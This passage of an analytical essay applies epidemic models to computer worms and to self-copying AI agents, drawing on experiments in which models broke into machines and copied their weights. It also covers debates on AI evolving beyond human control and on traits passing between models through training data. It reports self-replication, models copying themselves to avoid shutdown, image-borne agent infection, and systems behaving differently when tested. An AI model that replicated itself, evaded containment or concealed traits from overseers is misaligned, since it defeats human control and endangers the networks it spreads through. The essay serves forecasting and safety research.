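Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published the first full application of these models to computer viruses in 1991. Viruses then travelled mostly on diskettes, which people exchanged within almost closed groups, so the assumption that any machine could infect any other was plainly wrong. Kephart and White so put the SIS model on a network in which each machine was linked to only a few others. With fewer links, an infection spread more slowly and was more likely to die out early. If the links were also local, so that a machine's contacts were mostly linked to one another, growth could be roughly linear, because copies often reached machines that were already infected.

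IBM also had data to compare with the theory, having recorded virus incidents for six years among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, report that fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses had ever appeared in an incident, and that successful ones took months or years to become common. According to *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), most viruses were rare partly because they were below the epidemic threshold. This is plausible, though a virus would be just as rare if it reached antivirus researchers but was never really released to the public.

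In early 1992, news reports predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe hundreds of thousands of computers, and later reports said millions. The virus overwrote part of the hard disk if someone started the computer on 6 March. The same IBM records showed that it was not very common, and White and colleagues estimated that it would destroy data on about as many machines that day as ordinary disk failures would. The predicted disaster did not happen. Reports of virus incidents did reach a record in the two weeks before 6 March, but only because so many people were checking their computers. A growth curve fitted to those reports would have wrongly forecast a rapid spread.

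### Code Red and the logistic curve

A worm that picks internet addresses at random comes much closer to the assumption that any machine can infect any other. If it also spreads faster than people can clean or patch machines, γ is effectively zero, and both models reduce to the logistic equation:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Its solution is an S-shaped curve:

i = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(t − T)))

Here t is the time and T is the moment when half the vulnerable machines are infected. Growth is nearly exponential at first, with a doubling time of about 0.69/β, and reaches its fastest rate at T. It then slows because more attempts reach machines that already have the worm. For a worm of this kind, β is the number of addresses a copy tries per hour multiplied by the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines, so it depends on both the worm and the internet.

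Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this curve to Code Red's attempts on one organisation's network on 19 July 2001 and found a β of about 1.8 per hour. Their fit can be checked against separate figures from CAIDA (2001), a centre that measures internet traffic. CAIDA counted more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours, and more than 2,000 new ones a minute at the peak. The curve's maximum growth rate is βN/4, which for 359,000 machines is about 2,700 a minute. Growing from one machine to half the total would take about 7.1 hours. The outbreak began around 10:00 UTC and the fitted midpoint is just before 17:00 UTC, so the agreement is very good.

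An earlier version of Code Red was nearly the same program, but a mistake in its random number generator made every copy try the same sequences of addresses. As a result, this version spread only linearly and never infected many machines. Nobody could have predicted this difference in spread from even a careful count of vulnerable web servers.

Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as its author had programmed it to, but it survived on computers with wrong clocks and spread again on 1 August. Fitting the model to this second outbreak gave a β of about 0.7, meaning that infections doubled in about an hour rather than 23 minutes. Since the program was the same, Staniford and colleagues concluded that slightly under 40% of the original machines were still vulnerable. But Serazzi and Zanero report that CAIDA observed 275,000 infected machines at the August peak, 77% of the July total. The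 two counts may not be strictly comparable, since a computer that changes its address can be counted twice. Still, the gap suggests that something besides patching had lowered β, or that the simple model fit the second outbreak poorly. A forecaster who knew the program and had measured the first outbreak could still have been badly wrong about the second.

### Why Slammer slowed down

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began spreading on 25 January 2003. It was 376 bytes long and fitted in a single network packet, so a copy could send itself to address after address without waiting for replies. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds in the first minute and counted about 75,000 infected addresses, which they regard as a lower bound.

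A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that β was 0.69 ÷ 8.5, or about 0.082 per second. On the logistic curve, the time for one infected machine among N to become half of them is:

ln(N − 1) ÷ β = 11.2 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 140 seconds

Infecting 90% of the vulnerable machines would take another 27 seconds, so the worm should have reached that level in under three minutes. Moore and colleagues could say only that it did so within ten minutes. According to the presentation *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, the outbreak followed the classic model for roughly its first 40 seconds.

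Slammer slowed because its own traffic filled the network. Early on, an average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. At that rate, 75,000 copies would have tried 300 million a second, but the highest total that Moore and colleagues recorded was about 55 million. By the time most machines were infected, the average copy was therefore working at less than a fifth of its early speed. The logistic equation has a constant β, but Slammer's β fell as the number of copies rose.

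The measurements also became less reliable. Serazzi and Zanero modelled the internet as separate networks, with the worm spreading freely within each one but slowed by congested links between them. In their simulations, the number of attacks visible to outside monitors levelled off abruptly as links failed, while the number of infected machines kept growing, but more slowly. Monitors count only the attacks that reach them, so failed links can make an outbreak look as if it has stopped growing.

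### Patching and hubs

Cliff Zou and colleagues added congestion and patching to the equation for Code Red in what they called the two-factor model. In the symbols used here, it is:

di/dt = β(t)i(1 − i − q − r) − γi

Here q is the fraction of machines that people patched before the worm reached them, r is the fraction they cleaned and patched afterwards, and β(t) can fall over time as the network becomes congested. If β is constant and q is zero, the model reduces to the SIR model. Zou and colleagues assumed that people patch faster as more machines have been infected. Serazzi and Zanero find the results similar to the Code Red data, but object that the reason for choosing that patching equation is unclear. This matters for forecasting because a model with an adjustable β(t) and patching rate can be fitted to many curves after an outbreak, but a forecaster has to know in advance how people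 will respond.

Another complication is that some machines have far more contacts than others. In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani studied the SIS model on networks with hubs, which are machines with very many links. If an infection passes along each link at rate b, their approximation says that it can persist when:

b/γ > (average of k) ÷ (average of k²)

where k is the number of links a machine has. Suppose that 990 machines have 2 links each and 10 hubs have 200 each. The average of k is about 4 and the average of k² is about 404, so the threshold is roughly 1/100. If every machine had 4 links, it would be 1/4. The hubs barely change the average number of links, but they let an infection about 25 times weaker persist.

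In some networks the hubs are so large that the average of k² keeps growing as the network grows, and the threshold falls towards zero. Almost any infection could then persist, however slowly it spreads. Real networks are finite, so their threshold is low but not zero. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie, 2006) gives a related result for machines that become immune after being cleaned. An outbreak that starts small stays small if the ratio of the cure rate to the infection rate is larger than the network's spectral radius, a number calculated from a map of its links.

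Slammer picked addresses at random instead of following links, so hubs had little effect on which machines it targeted. Hubs would matter more for an AI assistant that passes text to the people and programs it corresponds with. Forecasting that kind of spread would require a map of who sends messages to whom, which outsiders rarely have.

### An epidemic model of AI agents

Xiangming Gu and colleagues (2024) applied an epidemic model directly to AI agents in *Agent Smith*. Their agents can read images and talk in random pairs, one asking questions and the other answering. An altered image can pass from the first agent to the second and make the agents that carry it behave harmfully. In each round of conversations, the fraction of agents carrying the image changes by:

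½βi(1 − i) − γi

Here β is the chance that an infected questioner passes the image on, and γ is the chance that an infected agent loses it. The equation includes a factor of one half because only the agents that answer, half of the total, can catch the infection. This is the SIS model in separate rounds, and the infection dies out if β is no larger than 2γ.

Gu and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of up to a million agents, and the image reached nearly all of them. The agents ran on a real AI model, so the simulations tested more than the equations. But the researchers paired the agents at random, which guaranteed even mixing. Kephart and White had dropped the assumption of even mixing because it was false for people sharing diskettes, and it may be just as false for assistants that work inside separate companies. The simulations are good evidence that such an image can pass reliably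 from agent to agent, but they contain no data on how often deployed agents meet.

### An illustration with copies of a whole AI system

Palisade Research's experiments provide enough numbers to attempt the same calculation for an AI system that copies its own weights and software. The result is an illustration rather than a forecast because several of its assumptions are probably false.

In the demonstration across four countries, Air and colleagues recorded three hops in 161 minutes, or about 54 minutes a hop. In their main tests, the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, produced a working copy in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Suppose that every copy makes one attempt every 54 minutes, that a third of the attempts succeed and that nobody removes any copies. The number of copies then grows by a third every 54 minutes, and the doubling time is:

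54 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.33 ≈ 130 minutes

This doubling time is more than three times the longer published estimate for Code Red and about 900 times Slammer's. But the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%, and the forecast is extremely sensitive to it because any error compounds about 27 times a day.

| Success per attempt | Doubling time | Copies after 24 hours, starting from one |
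|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10.6 hours | 5 |
| 20% | 3.4 hours | 130 |
| 33% | 2.2 hours | 2,250 |
| 50% | 1.5 hours | 53,000 |

The 6% row comes from a harder test, in which the agent had to set up the copy and also start the next attacker itself. The larger Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 such runs.

If people do remove copies, R is the number of attempts a copy makes before removal multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. At a 33% success rate, four attempts raise R above 1. At 6%, a copy needs more than 16 attempts, which would take about 15 hours. The 6% figure comes from two successes in 32 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 20%, so a copy might need as few as 5 attempts or 50 or more.

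How long copies survive matters at least as much as how often they succeed. At a 6% success rate, R would be about 0.8 if defenders removed each copy after 12 hours, and the outbreak would die out. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days. If each copy lasted that long and kept finding new targets, R would be about 16 at the same success rate. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

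### What breaks the estimate

The calculation combines the speed of a single successful chain with a success rate from a different set-up. Because that speed is based only on hops that worked, the true doubling time is longer than calculated if failed attempts usually take longer than successful ones.

More seriously, the agents received the name of each target, so the 54 minutes include no time for finding one. Suppose 10,000 machines on the internet could both run the model and be broken into. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, the kind Code Red used, so a copy trying them at random would need about 430,000 tries to find a suitable machine. At Code Red's speed of six tries a second, the search would take 20 hours and lengthen the doubling time from two hours to about two days. At Slammer's speed, the search would take less than two minutes. The number of suitable machines also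 limits the size of the outbreak, and nobody seems to know that number.

Bandwidth could also limit the spread, as it limited Slammer's, but much sooner because the model is so large. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, as much as 300 million Slammer packets. A link that carries one gigabit a second needs about 16 minutes to move it. The link can therefore carry fewer than four models an hour, however many copies are sending, so growth through it would be linear. In a minority of successful runs, the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of sending them. This would relieve some links, but it would also make the spread depend on a single website that could refuse the downloads.

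An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. If the agent could always compromise a third of the machines and never the other two thirds, its first round of attempts would succeed 33% of the time, the same as if every machine had a one-in-three chance of being compromised. But the spread would end with two thirds of the machines untouched. Real differences are less extreme but still large. Among the three machines with newly published flaws in the Toronto experiment, the worm gained full control of one in 13 of 27 attempts and of another in 15 of 17.

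The worm that Guan and colleagues built in Toronto also shows how misleading an exponential forecast could be. With a doubling time of 130 minutes, a single copy would fill a network of 33 machines in about 11 hours. The worm averaged 20.4 copies after a week. Guan and colleagues report that its growth was linear at first, then slowed as it neared the limits of the network and reached the machines hardest to break into.

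The experiment does not establish why the early growth was linear. The copies may have shared a fixed pool of processors to run the model, in which case more copies would not necessarily have meant proportionally more attacks. Averaging 15 runs that took off at different times could also make exponential growth look closer to linear. With only 33 machines, the number infected could double just five times, which makes the two kinds of growth hard to tell apart. The result does show that multiplying a success rate by the number of copies can give the wrong answer even when every target is vulnerable and undefended, though it doesn't show that AI worms grow linearly in general.

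Conditions outside a laboratory also change during an outbreak. People patch machines, block traffic and replace equipment, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the infection. The Brain virus, one of the first to spread on PCs, infected only diskettes, and White and colleagues attribute its decline to computers that started from hard disks. For AI agents, a new model release could raise success rates as quickly as better security lowers them. Opus 4.6 set up working copies far more often than Opus 4.5 had three months earlier, so a forecast based on the older model would soon have been out of date.

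An AI system might also vary its own rate of spread. Code Red did this crudely by stopping on a fixed date, which analysts could find by reading its code. A strategic system could slow down while defenders were watching and speed up when it expected a slow response, without a schedule that analysts could find in advance. Its past growth would then be of little use for forecasting its future growth, because β would depend partly on what the defenders did and on what the system expected them to do next.

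### What a trustworthy forecast would need

The most valuable measurement would be how long copies last when competent defenders are trying to remove them, because R can be well below 1 or far above it depending on that time. Researchers could measure it in exercises on isolated networks, with a defending team that does not know when or where the first copy will appear.

Researchers would also need to know how many reachable machines can run the model, and how long a copy takes to find one. They should measure success rates on a random sample of such machines, including well-defended ones, and count refusals and failed transfers. Since Slammer's infection rate, β, fell as it spread, they should measure the number of attempts per copy with 2, 20 and 200 copies sharing the same links and processors. For the Toronto design, the count should separate the machines that run the model from those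 that depend on them.

Forecasters should fit a model to the first day of an experiment, publish its prediction for the rest of the week and then compare that prediction with what happened, because a good fit to past data would not be enough to show that the model can forecast. The 15 Toronto runs would be a reasonable place to start, though they could test forecasts only for small networks without defenders.

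Forecasters could also wait for an outbreak to begin and estimate β from its early growth. Serazzi and Zanero describe a proposed warning system that does this for worms once 1% to 2% of the vulnerable machines are infected. On the logistic curve, an outbreak takes 4.6/β to grow from 1% of those machines to half. That would have left defenders less than a minute for Slammer and about two and a half hours for Code Red. With the illustrative doubling time of 130 minutes, they would have about 14 hours for an AI system, which is long enough for people to act. But the warning system relies partly on sensors that watch unused addresses for random attempts to connect. An AI agent that chose its targets from a company's own records might never contact one of those addresses.

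## Could self-copying AI evolve like a wild organism?

Simple epidemic models treat all copies of a program as alike. But an AI system that copied itself could in principle evolve, with its copies varying and undergoing selection. No published experiment seems to have shown this, and researchers disagree about how close current systems are to it.

### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must inherit the traits that cause this difference. None of these conditions requires genes or cells, so software can meet them.

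AI models already evolve, but people do the copying and decide which models to keep. Developers release many different models, users copy some far more than others, and a modified version of an open-weight model keeps most of the original's traits.

AI agents that copy themselves in experiments fall short of evolving like wild organisms, mainly because their copies don't inherit differences in behavior. In the Palisade tests, for instance, every copy of a model had the same weights, so the descendants of one that happened to comply would be just as likely to refuse. Refusals would therefore persist, even though a copy that refuses leaves no descendants.

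The Toronto worm, which sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure, came closer to evolving. If new copies kept a rewrite and spread better because of it, natural selection would have begun. Accidental copying errors would probably add little variation, because computers routinely check large files for errors during transfer.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it. No AI system can build its own chips or power stations. But viruses evolve quickly even though they depend on cells they can't build, so an AI population that lived on other people's computers could still evolve.

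### What evolved in Tierra and Avida

In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer populated by short programs that copied themselves. The programs competed for memory and processing time, and random errors changed some of the copies. Ray wrote the rules and the first replicator, which was 80 instructions long, and later programs arose through mutation and selection.

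In Tierra, shorter programs took over at first because they copied themselves faster. Then parasites appeared, some only 45 instructions long, which had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, these were followed by hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites, programs that were immune to them, and programs that cooperated. Nobody had planned this, and no program could represent another program or intend to exploit it.

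Tierra is strong evidence that software can evolve harmful behaviour without a mind, but Ray designed its programming language so that programs often still ran after a random change. Random changes to ordinary software usually break it or do nothing.

Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved 1,000 small neural networks for 6,000 generations. Each network copied a string of 100 bits that described its own design, and its copying mistakes became its offspring's mutations. To keep most mutations from being fatal, the researchers first trained a separate network to translate the strings into working code. The population adapted, and its mutation rate evolved too. The networks inherited only a design and learned their weights from scratch, so the experiment is very different from a language model copying itself.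 But it shows that a neural network's own errors can supply the variation that selection needs.

In Avida, a later system of the same kind as Tierra, programs get processing time for performing logical operations that the experimenters choose. People therefore set part of what counts as success, though they don't design the programs that achieve it. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported that 23 of 50 Avida populations evolved the hardest operation when simpler ones were also rewarded with processing time. When only the hardest operation was rewarded, none of 50 populations evolved it.

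### Competition and domestication

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that selection will shape commercial AI even while people control its development. Companies and armed forces will adopt the agents that work best, and will hand them more decisions to keep up with rivals that do the same. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better, and firms that insist on the stricter rule will lose ground. Over many rounds of selection, agents that deceive people, gain influence and avoid shutdown will become common, though nobody set out to build them.

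Hendrycks uses "selfish" for agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans, which is closer to the everyday sense of the word than to Dawkins's. He adds that one careful developer would not be enough to prevent such agents, because less careful developers would outcompete it.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply published in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces", which place evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately they copy and how much an individual's success depends on its own features. A population can meet the minimal conditions and still be a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. They argue that AI development is such a case because engineers borrow improvements from unrelated systems, redesign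 large parts at once and choose the results with a purpose in mind.

Boudry and Friederich argue that the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the evolutionary process. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has regained that control. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from mating, so selection made many breeds meek. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, but the outcome differs because people decide which dogs breed. Similarly, OpenAI decided what to build and release as GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself and competing in the wild.

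Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Some breeders wanted aggressive dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. But if people control the copying, the outcome depends on what they want and how well they choose. Competition may still push them into bad choices, as Hendrycks fears, though this depends partly on the penalties. If courts and customers punish companies whose agents break the law, companies have less reason to sell such agents. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation, and conclude that even ruthless market competition need not favour selfish AI.

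An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide the traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so the hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but they acknowledge that it does not rule out ordinary training producing such a system without generations of selection.

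### Breeders and ecosystems

The virus-evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry published a longer warning, *Evolvable AI*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

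They also think current techniques are moving towards the ecosystem side. Their most advanced example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write a changed version of one, and tests the new version on programming problems. Boudry objects that people chose those problems, so people still decide which agents have offspring. He seems right about this system, but the system shows that people can already leave variation to a language model, which makes the choice of tests their main control.

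Boudry condensed his objections into a July 2026 PNAS commentary, arguing that Müller and his co-authors overstated how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting in the Fudan experiments and broken into machines to make unauthorised copies in Palisade's. The Fudan result partly supports them, since a few of those systems copied themselves when they discovered a planned shutdown. "Unauthorised" is misleading for the Palisade tests, because the researchers told the agents to break in and copy themselves. Müller and his co-authors acknowledge that neither result came from evolution.

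The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, arguing that the worst outcome could be the collapse of human society. Boudry answers that precaution can also do harm, citing countries that suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots even though the disease caused far more of them.

Both sides agree that AI copying itself without supervision would be dangerous, and both support banning the release of self-replicating agents. Boudry even finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, through accident or malice. He disagrees with the PNAS paper about how soon that could happen and whether people could then contain the damage.

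### Do many human selectors add up to blind selection?

When anyone can modify and copy an open-weight model, no single breeder is in charge. Müller and his co-authors argue that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", because hobbyists, platforms and criminals all influence which models spread. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of people making separate decisions. He adds that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same dangerous direction.

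Boudry is right that selection among large numbers of AI systems need not be blind. But people can also drive selection without controlling reproduction. Farmers who weeded rice fields by hand pulled up the barnyard grass they could recognise, and over many generations some of the grass came to look like rice, though no farmer wanted it to. A developer that chooses which model to release is like a dog breeder. A platform that deletes the AI accounts it detects is more like the rice farmers, because if the remaining accounts could copy themselves, the deletions would favour accounts that look human.

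Some cases lie in between, as when a company promotes whichever chatbot keeps people talking longest. The company controls the copying, but it may be selecting for flattery or dependence without knowing it. Boudry attributes such harm to human intentions, like the pursuit of profit. That may settle who is to blame, but the company could still breed traits it didn't expect.

### Does selecting for intelligence weaken control?

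Müller and his co-authors argue that comparing AI to domesticated species is falsely reassuring. Farmers mostly bred animals and plants for traits such as coat colour or milk, they say, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive capacity, which closes the cognitive gap that lets humans stay in control. This contrast is too sharp, because dog breeders also selected for obedience, which directly affects control. Boudry's counterexample is chess computers, which now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control.

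Chess programs, however, can only choose moves on a board, so greater skill gives them no new way to affect their operators. An agent that can use other computers can more easily apply its skills to other tasks. Successive Claude models became far better at setting up working copies in the Palisade tests, though Anthropic was presumably not selecting them for this ability. Boudry is right that intelligence does not bring a desire to escape, but greater intelligence makes an escape more likely to succeed if an instruction or a training fault leads a system to try.

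Control also depends on whether people can tell which systems are safe. Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, a method that can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, it has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 test tasks without failing. Boudry accepts that there is some risk but points out that dog breeders judged animals by appearance and behaviour for millennia without understanding genetics.

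An incident in Avida suggests why that precedent may not be enough. Charles Ofria, one of its creators, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test environment by its inputs and stopped copying themselves there. This happened without any awareness of being tested, because mutants that behaved differently during the test were the ones that survived it.

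### Random mutation and planned redesign

In evolution by random mutation, selection can favour a useful change only after it has occurred by accident. Suppose getting past a defence takes three changes to a program, and each occurs by accident in one copy in 1,000. If no change helps without the others, only one copy in a billion will have all three. If each helps a little by itself, selection can accumulate them one at a time, as in the Avida populations that earned rewards for simpler operations. An AI system that understood the defence could put all three changes into its next copy.

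A self-copying AI could also pass on what it had learned. Animals do not normally transmit skills through their genes, but an agent can save a successful method in its notes or software and copy the file. In its announcement of the PNAS paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gave this inheritance of "acquired" traits as a reason AI could evolve faster than organisms. The biologist Rob Brooks, in an article that Stuff reprinted, compares the process to horizontal gene transfer, in which bacteria acquire useful genes from unrelated neighbours. An AI system could likewise work out what it needs, find suitable code and add it to itself.

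Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point to Continual Harness, a system that lets an agent revise its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. The system changes one agent and does not produce a population of them. If such an agent also copied itself, its copies could start with everything it had learned.

It is uncertain how much faster AI would evolve than living organisms. Hendrycks imagines AI systems modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. But in Palisade's four-country demonstration, a copy took about 54 minutes to produce the next one, which allows about 27 generations a day. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can go through 72 a day when it has plenty of food. For now, then, any faster evolution in AI would have to come mostly from larger improvements in each generation.

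An agent can rewrite its instructions in seconds without moving its weights, but finding out whether the rewrite works may take much longer, especially if it is meant to help the agent survive a defender's response. Redesign can also fail because models still write faulty code, as the Toronto worm often did.

Boudry and Friederich argue that if AI systems planned their own evolution, it would no longer be blind and need not make them selfish. Planning changes how variants arise, but it doesn't stop some from outnumbering others. If some systems redesign themselves to do a task better and others to make more copies of themselves, the second group will tend to become more common unless someone controls how both groups copy themselves.

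### Does partial containment breed resistance?

According to the PNAS paper, any containment of evolving AI that is less than 100% effective will select for the ability to get around it. Antibiotic resistance supports this claim. According to the National Academies, penicillin easily cured most *Staphylococcus aureus* infections when it became available in the 1940s, but most strains now resist it. *Recognition–decision–execution* notes that even doses too weak to stop bacteria from growing can favour resistant variants.

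Yet imperfect containment sometimes works. Vaccination never reached everyone at risk of smallpox, but the disease died out before a variant that could evade the vaccine spread. Strong containment leaves fewer copies in which a resistant variant could arise.

Suppose that 100 copies of an AI system escape and defenders hold R below 1. At an R of 0.8, those copies produce about 400 more before the outbreak ends. At 0.2, they produce about 25. The chance that at least one new copy can evade the defence depends on how often a copy changes in a way that lets it do so.

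| Share of new copies with an evading change | R = 0.8 | R = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 22% |

Containment that is far from perfect can therefore work if changes that evade it are rare and defenders act early and forcefully. Planned redesign matters because a system that understands the defence may produce such changes far more often than random errors would. The PNAS paper's claim is too strong for replicators that vary only by accident, but it may hold for ones that redesign themselves.

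Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, and he cites computer viruses, which have fought antivirus software for decades without a truly catastrophic result. But his paper with Friederich lists most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they do not vary. The history of malware is therefore weak evidence of how well defenders would cope with software that evolves by itself, and better evidence of how well they cope with human attackers, who plan and redesign. Defenders have kept pace well enough to keep computers usable, despite outbreaks as costly as NotPetya, but those attackers worked at human speed.

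Boudry also points out that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations, and that viruses often become less lethal. The chytrid fungus and myxoma virus showed that neither is guaranteed. The fungus outlives the species it wipes out, and a feral AI could similarly ruin one company's computers and keep running on another's.

### Measurable thresholds

Rana and Singh think that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to enforce until regulators can measure when a system has crossed from one to the other. They propose assessing whether an AI system can:

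- create new instances of itself
- pass on persistent features, such as memories, tools or code
- vary those features
- face selection, whether from users, tests or attempts at removal
- act on its environment, for example through a browser or cloud account

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing which version of a prompt, memory or set of weights came from which. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke each variant.

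These proposals are more specific than a general warning, but most are prohibitions or properties to check and set no numerical limits. Almost any commercial agent with a memory already has features that persist and is subject to selection by its users. Dangerous systems would be easier to distinguish by whether they can copy themselves without permission and whether the copies inherit changes that help them spread.

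Genetic engineers do have a numerical limit on escapes. *Next generation biocontainment systems for engineered organisms* cites a US guideline that treats an escape rate below one in 100 million cells as acceptably safe, but warns that this may not be enough as people use engineered organisms on a larger scale. A litre of dense bacterial culture can contain a trillion cells, so a system that only just met the limit could let about 10,000 escape. A limit for AI would also have to account for the number of agents running. If each of a million agents had a one-in-a-million chance per day of starting an unauthorised copy, people should expect about one a day.

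## Can behaviours spread between AI systems through text and data?

An AI system can pass on a behaviour without moving its weights or breaking into a machine. A model that trains on another model's output may pick up its behaviours, and an agent that reads another agent's messages may follow instructions in them. In laboratory tests, a preference has passed down ten generations of models, and a harmful message has passed along chains of five agents. There is much less evidence of this outside the laboratory.

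### Memes and copying

Dawkins ended *The Selfish Gene* by proposing that culture has its own replicators, such as tunes, catchphrases and fashions in clothes. He called them memes. A successful meme needs fidelity (its copies resemble it), fecundity (it gets copied often) and longevity. In the 1990s Dennett stressed that a meme, like a virus, can spread without benefiting its carriers. In *The Meme Machine* (1999), the psychologist Susan Blackmore limited memes to what people copy by imitation. She later suggested that computers could give rise to another replicator, information that machines copy and select without people.

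The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts the memetic view that culture spreads mainly by copying, though he grants that its simplicity is attractive. He argues in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that one item can cause another very similar one without the second being a copy. One person's laugh can set off another's, for example, but the second person did not learn how to laugh from the first. A copy must get the information that makes it similar from the original. Sperber thinks people mostly reconstruct ideas, working out what a speaker meant and filling in the rest from what they already know.

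He proposed a thought experiment in which each person in a chain redraws the previous person's picture. A five-pointed star survives because everyone recognises it and draws their own, while a meaningless scribble soon changes. Scott-Phillips ran this as a real experiment, and notes that rival schools of cultural evolution agree that people reconstruct culture but disagree about how much this matters.

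Copying a computer file meets Sperber's condition better than almost anything in human culture. Every character in the copy comes from the original, so a random scribble is reproduced as accurately as a familiar shape like a star. When language models summarise or paraphrase, however, they reconstruct the content much as people do. Whether a behaviour that passes between AI systems has really been copied therefore depends on how it was transmitted.

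### Traits that pass through training data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait its training data never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything else. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. This student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Control students trained on lists from a model without the instruction showed no such rise.

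Harmful traits also passed from teacher models to students. One teacher had become broadly malicious after its developers trained it to write insecure code. Students trained on its number lists gave harmful answers almost 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for controls, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

A model's numbers can transmit a love of owls because the model uses the same weights for both. Instructing a teacher model to love owls slightly changes which numbers it picks. If a student model starts with the same weights, the easiest way to match those choices may be to change in the same direction as the teacher, which also gives the student the love of owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding that the effect depends mainly on the few places in the text where teachers with different traits would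 write different things. Ignoring those places during training mostly removes the effect.

An independent replication supports the original finding but shows that the effect is uneven. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained each student on 10,000 number lists. Students built on the model Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers when their teacher favoured him, compared with 0.06% for controls. But students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers were less likely than controls to name those animals. Another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect for any trait.

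A simple classifier could barely distinguish number lists from a teacher model that preferred pandas from the control lists. The effect could still be real, because a bias too slight to notice in one list can add up over 10,000. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In small Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, which means much of it came from the frequencies rather than any pattern in their order. In OLMo models, only 5% to 36% survived.

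Tang and colleagues also varied how much the teacher and student had in common. The table shows their results for Pythia models. The middle column gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, which rarely happens by chance.

| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
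| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the original training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The two models don't strictly need a common origin, but without one the effect is usually tiny. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. A Qwen student trained on a million lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student trained on the same kind of data did so in a few percent. Each result comes from a single training run.

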